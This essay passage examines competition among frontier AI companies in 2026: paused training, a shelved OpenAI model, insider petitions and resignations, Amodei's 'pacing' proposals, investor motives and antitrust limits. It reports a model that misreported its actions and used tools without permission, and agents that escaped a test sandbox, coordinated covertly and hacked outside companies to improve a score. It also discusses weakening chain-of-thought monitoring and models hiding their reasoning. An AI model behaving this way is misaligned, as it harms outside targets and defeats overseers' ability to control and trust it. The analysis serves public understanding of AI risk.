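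On September 28, with the second pause still on, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) adds that the model had got worse on two important tests. It didn't always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without the user's permission and tried to use outside tools or services, even where that might be unsafe.

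This is the clearest case in the period, because the earlier date is known, at least to the month, and the launch didn't happen. CSET's term "costly signal" fits it well, since OpenAI gave up the sales rather than just promising to. Commercial pressure remained, as Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day.

One reason not to read too much into the cancellation is that OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, released less than four weeks before. Suppose that having a leading model on sale is worth $30 million more than having none, that an upgrade would add only $8 million to that, and that releasing either one brings an expected loss of $20 million from accidents. A company applying the same standards to both should launch the first model and shelve the upgrade. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a flawed model if a rival were clearly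 ahead, when the temptation to release it would be greatest.

A model with these faults is also a bad product. Businesses pay for agents that do what they ask and report it truthfully, and a customer whose agent logs in to the wrong system will complain or sue. Safety and commercial interests therefore aligned, at least in part. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that was also better at helping someone make a virus.

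A shortage of computing power may have helped too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that GPT-6 Astra was so popular that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. A company gains less from attracting new customers when it can't serve the ones it has. This shortage can't explain the August pause, which came before Astra went on sale, but it would have somewhat reduced the business lost through a cancellation in late September.

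OpenAI announced on October 23 that it was resuming frontier training with stronger defenses. It had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and the headings of *Securing our frontier model training environment* list escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the results. On November 18, the company set out its whole process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has tightened its requirements for training, testing and release since July. The summary also says that each model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use and again before public release, and that the company will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short.

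These requirements add reviews, which slow releases unless OpenAI starts the work earlier or automates it. This is a real change from April 2025, when OpenAI talked about making its tests keep up with its releases. But only one company's change is described here, it followed an accident, and the most detailed evidence for it comes from OpenAI's own posts.

### Launches that coincide by chance

When two companies launch models in the same week, reporters often present the second launch as a response to the first. Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a week later, according to a New York Times article reposted by JL (2025) in *The Tech Sector Is Closing In On OpenAI Which Has Some Disadvantages*. Counting GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, three companies released four major models in about a month. SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence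 'Arms Race'?* describes companies taking the lead with a new release throughout the year, then losing it to a rival's next one.

Launches would often fall close together even if the companies ignored one another completely. Suppose four companies each launch a major model once every 60 days, on days unrelated to the others' launches. If "close" means within a week before or after, which is a 15-day window, each rival has a 15 in 60 chance, or 25%, of launching close to a given company's launch. The chance that at least one of the three rivals does so is 58%, so more than half of all launches would look like competitive timing when they were coincidences.

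If the companies launch every 30 days, the figure rises to 88%. A company that launches monthly would also share a launch date with one of its three rivals about once a year by chance, and more often if they all avoid weekends and holidays. Six days before it published 吕's report, the same newspaper announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models and cut prices, by up to 50%, on the same day. The companies may have timed these moves to compete with each other, since two price cuts on one day are harder to explain by chance than two launches, but the shared date doesn't prove it.

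Companies also have shared reasons to launch at the same time. They buy chips from the same suppliers, so new computing power tends to reach them in the same months, and they all want something new to show before the end of the year.

Some launches do respond to a rival without harming testing. A company might finish a model, test it fully and hold it until a competitor makes an announcement, because the press will then compare the two. In that case the rival's launch sets the date, and the model has had more time for tests than it needed. Anthropic could not have built Opus 4.5 in the week after Gemini 3 came out, but it could have decided during that week to release the model on the Monday.

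Launches that are far apart in time may also be closely connected. If the insiders are right, ChatGPT was a response to chatbots that no rival had yet released. A researcher who looked only for launches within a week of each other would miss this important case.

### Records that would settle the question

A company's internal planning documents could show whether it cut testing to launch sooner after a rival's announcement, which launch dates alone can't show. In a hypothetical case, a calendar saved on March 1 might schedule a launch for May 20, with six weeks of testing. A rival announces a new model on March 10, and a calendar saved on March 12 schedules the launch for April 22, with two weeks of testing. The company has moved the launch forward 28 days by cutting 28 days of testing. If it had kept the six weeks of testing and taken the 28 days from the marketing campaign, competition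 would have changed the launch date without reducing the safety work.

One pair of calendars wouldn't be enough, because companies often change their plans. If a company moves 10% of its launches forward in an ordinary month and 40% in a month when a rival has announced something, then it would have moved a quarter of that second group anyway. Working this out for a real company would also require its calendars for months without a rival's announcement, which a plaintiff would probably not think to request.

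Records of refused requests matter as much as records of changed dates. When a company refuses a request for a delay, as reportedly happened before GPT-5.2, the launch date may never change, so comparing calendars wouldn't reveal the refusal. A tester's message asking for two more weeks, along with the reply, would show it. A test log that gives the model version for each result would also help, because a company can truthfully report months of testing even when most of it was on an older version than the one it sold.

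The documents would also have to show what the company believed about its rivals at the time. In November 2022, the important fact was that a few executives were worried about those rivals, and unless one of them wrote that down, the best evidence is what they told colleagues who later spoke to a reporter.

Companies are unlikely to publish any of this, but outside testers are better placed to do so. OpenAI says it uses them for its most capable models. Testers know when they received a model, which version it was, when their access ended and whether they asked for longer. They could publish those four facts for every model without revealing anything about how it works, as long as the companies agreed not to forbid it by contract.

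## Essays and resignations that call the race a danger

The companies have not published the calendars and test logs that could show how a rival affected a launch. In 2026, however, people who work there began to speak more openly about competitive pressure. They said that the race itself was dangerous, which none of the executives had said in the interviews described earlier, but they seldom mentioned a particular launch.

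On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. An accident at OpenAI seven weeks later made such warnings seem more realistic.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

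OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its August investigation that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been sharing such a board for months during training, and that the company noticed only after the break-in.

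The attack did little economic damage, but it alarmed researchers because the agents had organized themselves to attack targets nobody had asked them to. Axios reported that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

The break-in doesn't show that competition made OpenAI careless. OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them, and a company with no rivals could also have overlooked a message board. But if OpenAI could miss it for months, it was building capable agents faster than it was learning to supervise them, and its competitors might be doing the same.

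### Employees ask for a brake

A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios.

Here, people at four companies admit that their employers are rivals. They also come close to an admission about safety, because they say competition kept those employers from taking a precaution that might soon be necessary. But they weren't speaking for their employers, and in the quoted passage they don't accuse any company of shortening a test.

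Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. His involvement makes the petition weaker evidence of dissent among the staff and stronger evidence of what OpenAI's management was willing to let the public hear.

Some signatories went further individually. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

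Citing competitive pressure may not win much public sympathy. The newsletter *fp week in review 43* reports one observer's warning that ordinary people will take it to mean "we don't want to stop making money". That interpretation is unfair to employees who would accept lower profits if every company had to, but it is reasonable to ask an employer that could slow down and doesn't whether money is the reason.

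### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race between the two companies. He wrote, in a post quoted by Curi and colleagues, that "neither company is acting responsibly". He accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report in which Coxon estimated that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027.

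Coxon named two rivals and blamed the race for their behavior, which few insiders had done so plainly. Quitting a well-paid job also shows more conviction than publishing an essay. But he was describing the companies' overall direction, and the quoted posts contain no date, model or test that an outsider could check.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied the same week. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

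Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, but he thought Anthropic was trying its best, not acting irresponsibly. They could agree on every fact about Anthropic's research and still disagree about whether a company with no plan for superintelligence should be building toward it.

Umoh describes their choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that members of a failing institution can either leave or stay and speak up. People who stay keep their influence, while those who leave can speak more freely. But the longer those who leave have helped build something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from a wish for forgiveness. Hubinger's reply suggests that Anthropic employees can say alarming things in public without resigning, but it doesn't show that doing so changes the company's plans.

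### What OpenAI's chief scientist admitted

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. Pachocki writes that developers grow AI more than they design it, because they repeat a simple optimization step on enormous computers and get a system whose overall behavior nobody can fully describe. He expects this process to lead to recursive self-improvement and says nobody is prepared for the consequences.

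Much of the essay is about the weaknesses of OpenAI's own methods. The company rewards models for behaving well, which works in most cases but can fail in situations unlike those in training. At Hugging Face, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking into computers. OpenAI's main way of catching such behavior is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less, for three reasons:

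- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Supervision can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can also solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

Later, in his most important remark about competition, he writes that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He names no rival, but a company can be at the frontier only in comparison with others, so he is admitting to rivalry. He doesn't say that OpenAI skipped a safety test, but his admission is in one respect more troubling than that, because competition has helped push OpenAI toward a kind of research that he thinks calls for "extreme caution".

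Pachocki writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. He also says that the current path leads to greatly accelerated research, which may not be the right collective choice. Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing the essay under the same title, highlights the point that developers can steer progress and have so far steered it mostly toward self-improvement.

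On behalf of OpenAI, Pachocki promises to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", meaning the company will stop making its models bigger and more capable without waiting for its competitors to do the same. OpenAI decides when this is needed, but the promise had some substance because the company had already paused part of its training in August. Pachocki also wants governments, auditors or international bodies to turn voluntary safety frameworks into requirements for every developer.

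As Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI also reported that day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. The figure showed how much there was to slow down.

A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), accuses Pachocki of contradicting himself by arguing both that OpenAI has to be fastest and that everyone should slow down. It predicts that only the first will happen. The two positions are consistent for a company in a prisoner's dilemma. The prediction is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI controls its own speed but can only ask others to slow down.

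The same commentary makes a better objection to Pachocki's technical plan. OpenAI intends to build an automated AI researcher and have it work on alignment, but if the company can't reliably monitor its models' reasoning, it will have trouble checking whether that researcher's solutions work. Pachocki's answer is to keep people involved in each round of improvement and to go only as fast as confidence in safety allows, which would help only if OpenAI accepted the delays.

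### Amodei's case for slowing down

Six days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says two things changed his mind: AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors, and the Hugging Face agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

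He doesn't regret having gone ahead in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

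In an invented example, researchers have a 25% chance each year of finding the safety method they need, and dangerous models are three years away. The models then have a 42% chance of arriving first, and two more years would cut that to 24%. But Pachocki writes that progress on safety has usually been intertwined with progress on the models. If slowing the models halved the researchers' yearly chance to 12.5%, the models would have a 51% chance of arriving first even with the two extra years, which is worse than not slowing down. Amodei's plan works only if today's models give safety researchers enough to work on, which is why the comparison with bacteria matters so much.

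He proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
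3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, provided that each side can verify what the other is doing.

Pacing in this sense doesn't mean that companies stop training models. Amodei expects progress still to "seem fast".

He writes that "A race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's dangers more acute. That is a remarkable statement from the head of a company about to sell shares, but he doesn't say which companies are racing. A few lines later, he says that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". He is more specific about technical matters, admitting that self-improvement is starting to happen at Anthropic and that the company has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. He never says that competition caused any of Anthropic's failures, though it might have encouraged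 them.

The essay commits Anthropic only to the first step. Umoh points out that the limits on speed depend on the whole industry. Anthropic had already explained that it wouldn't go first because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation. Stephen Downes (2026) cites this statement secondhand, from another newsletter, in a commentary on Amodei's essay. He doubts that the proposed measures address the danger Amodei describes. His doubt is reasonable for the first step alone, because evaluators can report that a swarm has escaped but can't make the next model less capable.

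Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the proposal easier for a competitor to accept but gives critics grounds to say that he is asking for safety without Anthropic giving anything up.

### The other companies agree

Altman replied on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He called employee-like access for evaluators a great idea and promised that "we will do the same". Musk replied, "Dario is right." According to Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Google's leaders also endorsed a slowdown, so people at the top of four competing companies had done so within 24 hours.

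Altman's reply carries more weight than Musk's because outsiders can check whether he keeps his commitment to have staff from METR or a similar group inside OpenAI. Musk's three-word reply doesn't commit xAI to anything. He had also spent the summer conceding that Anthropic's models were better than his, and a slowdown gives a company that is behind more time to catch up.

Three years earlier, Pichai had asked what it would mean for Google to pause if others didn't. Now the others were saying that they wanted to slow down together. If they all meant it, the companies were in something like a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, because it too gains when its competitors slow down. The difference would show in how each company acts once another has slowed. Anthropic carried on when OpenAI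 paused part of its training in August.

### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes a conflict inside Anthropic's own strategy. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei is more candid here than anywhere in the September essay, where he blamed commercial incentives in general. He now concedes that Anthropic's success makes its competitors go faster. Altman described the reverse, a competitor speeding up his own company, when he promised to "pull up some releases" after DeepSeek. Amodei adds that Anthropic has surely handled the tension imperfectly, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

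He explains for the first time in these essays how he uses hiring to spread good practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in it. Competition for researchers thus spreads safety practices in a way that competition for customers may not, because researchers can judge them far better than most buyers can.

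Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but warns that candidates may say they care about Anthropic's practices just to get a job there, which would give other companies a false idea of what researchers want. His larger complaint is that Anthropic races toward superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and draws others into both races. He also thinks the top it is aiming for is still far too low.

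Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Nobody has measured the difference. Anthropic should probably drop back if in second place it would keep 80% of its influence on other companies' safety practices while adding half as much to their speed, but leading makes more sense if it would keep only 20%, and it has a commercial reason to believe the lower figure.

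The second essay asks for more than the first. Amodei outlines a federal law with five parts:

- assessments of the risks that models pose,
- testing and auditing,
- embedded evaluators,
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement,
- and measures to pace frontier development.

He says Anthropic has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalize them. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. That promise is as large as the one in OpenAI's old Charter and has the same weakness, because only Anthropic can say what it believes.

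Some of the September plan is under way. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the industry. The US government has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI has held back a finished model and tightened its reviews. None of these measures is the agreed limit on speed that Amodei called for in his second step.

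### Do the warnings help to sell shares?

*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, notes that Amodei's first essay appeared a day after Reuters reported that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a share sale, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. An analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, told the newspaper that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". The newspaper also lists computing deals that fit badly with a slowdown: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX.

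The newspaper has its own reasons to present American safety concerns as a trick, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips. The deals are still evidence, because a company that expected to grow slowly wouldn't need so much computing power. They don't prove that Anthropic will use the chips to train stronger models as fast as it can, since serving customers and testing models also take a great deal of computing power.

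Investors may not like to hear a chief executive say his product is advancing too fast. Martin notes that shares in AI companies fell in the days after the essay. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 1% drop would cost Anthropic's owners $20 billion on paper. They could gain as much if the warning convinced investors that rules would protect the company's lead.

Albergotti (2026) raises a subtler version of the objection, based on costs, in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, arguing that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Four companies might each spend $50 billion a year on better models, mostly to keep level with one another. If they all cut back to $30 billion, each would keep its customers and save $20 billion. Investors would welcome such a deal even if it did nothing for safety.

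What OpenAI and Anthropic did before their share sales is more informative than their essays. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, according to Martin. That is a sacrifice, though perhaps a small one, because investors might have paid less for a company that had just lost control of its agents. Anthropic didn't delay its sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and Anthropic went public two months later.

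Anthropic's share sale gives the company money for more computing power and gives its new shareholders a reason to want fast growth, although Amodei could answer that a sale doesn't speed up a model by itself. Delaying the sale would have been a simple way for Anthropic to show that it was willing to give something up.

### Who would pay the evaluators?

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, objects most strongly to letting companies write their own rules. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that Anthropic agreed to admit its evaluators, whereas the law requires banks to admit supervisors, and a bank that ignores one can face an enormous fine.

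Karpf also asks how much the evaluators would be paid. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers they work beside earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and someone who hopes to be hired there is unlikely to write a damning report. If they earn the same as the engineers, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf thinks the most likely model is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

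Amodei has partly met this objection. In his first essay he called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and in the second he made embedded evaluators part of his proposed law. A law could let a regulator choose and pay the evaluators, and could let it fine a company that withdrew their access. Karpf would still distrust rules that resemble what Anthropic already does. He says Amodei has consistently favored regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, and he writes in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the essay's proposals have "the vague shape of a good idea".

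The rules don't all favor the same companies, however. An audit that costs $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's sales at its recent rate, but 10% of sales at a start-up with $500 million in revenue. A researcher at Fudan University told Global Times that compliance costs would slow competitors more than leaders. But a speed limit that applies only to the most capable models holds back the leader while everyone else catches up. The charge of self-interest is therefore stronger against Amodei's audits than against his speed limit, unless the limit also binds companies that are behind.

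Even evaluators without power could be useful, because working inside the company would let them see changed schedules and refused requests, which outsiders have almost never been able to check. Their usefulness depends largely on whether they may publish what they find.

### Lobbying against the message

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores raised a different doubt as the September warnings began. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite, as quoted by Curi and colleagues. His criticism included the trade associations that companies fund, which can oppose a bill without any member having to oppose it by name.

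OpenAI's record partly supports him. In 2025 it used competition with China to argue for looser rules, and four days before its employees' petition appeared, it signed Nvidia's letter in favor of open models, which are hard to recall once released. Amodei has at least taken public positions that a lobbyist would find hard to contradict quietly. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter. He adds that obeying it shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness. Both positions would cost Anthropic money if Congress adopted them.

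Bores's test is good because it doesn't require anyone to guess what an executive believes. If a company says the race is dangerous, its lobbyists and trade associations should support binding limits when legislators write them, including limits that would delay its own next model.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

The American government has so far given the companies little reason to expect such limits. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters."

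Chinese commentary lends some support to his prediction. The article in Huxiu argues that a country trying to catch up never will if it slows down, and it urges China to keep its own pace. The Chinese government was less definite. Asked about Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for joint development of AI and criticized "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", Global Times reported. He didn't say whether China would accept a limit.

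Amodei agrees with Bessent that authoritarian states must not get there first, but disagrees about how much time America has. Suppose American companies are one year of progress ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese companies continue at the same pace. The lead then lasts two years, in which the Americans make only one year's progress, so they gain an extra year for safety work. If tighter chip controls also slow Chinese companies by a quarter, the lead lasts four years and the gain is two. These gains roughly match the "year or two" Amodei hopes for, and they explain why he combines a slowdown at home with export controls.

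The calculation fails if the lead is only a few months, or if Chinese companies can copy American models faster than they could develop their own. It also leaves America with no lead at the end, which is what Bessent fears. Amodei's third step, an agreement with China, is meant to be in place before then. But export controls may make that agreement harder to reach, because Chinese analysts already describe his proposals as an attempt to lock in an American advantage.

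Bessent's argument about China, like the companies' own, doesn't require the four American companies to race one another. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China could still make all four give their testers more time, if the American lead was large enough to absorb the delay.

### Could competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If companies agree to hold back better products, their customers have to keep paying for worse ones. The four companies that saved $20 billion each in the earlier example would give a court good reason to be suspicious. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

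Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from new competitors. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, had already called Amodei's proposal "a regulatory capture". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

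The companies may need an antitrust exemption less than they suggest. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of legal protection and oversight. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special treatment. One of the answers it offered was that the two can already be distinguished under existing law.

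How easily companies could defend an agreement in court depends on what they agree to do. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models takes nothing away from customers. A common test that every model must pass before release may delay some products, but a court could weigh that delay against the accidents the test prevents. A promise not to launch a stronger model before June is much harder to defend, but that kind of agreement would do the most to slow the race.

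Public statements also carry some legal risk. Competitors may lawfully act alike if each decides for itself, but a plaintiff can use their statements as evidence of an agreement. In September, Altman suggested to *Fortune* that leading companies were discussing collective action, as Umoh reported. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed that month, customers accuse four companies of making such an agreement. Executives who want to reassure the public that the companies will slow down together have to avoid implying that they have already agreed to do so.

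The law that Amodei proposed in November would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey a speed limit set by Congress aren't conspiring with one another. They may also lobby for it together. But Congress would have to pass it, and the executive branch has shown little enthusiasm for it. In the meantime, antitrust law doesn't prevent any company from slowing down on its own, as OpenAI did in August.
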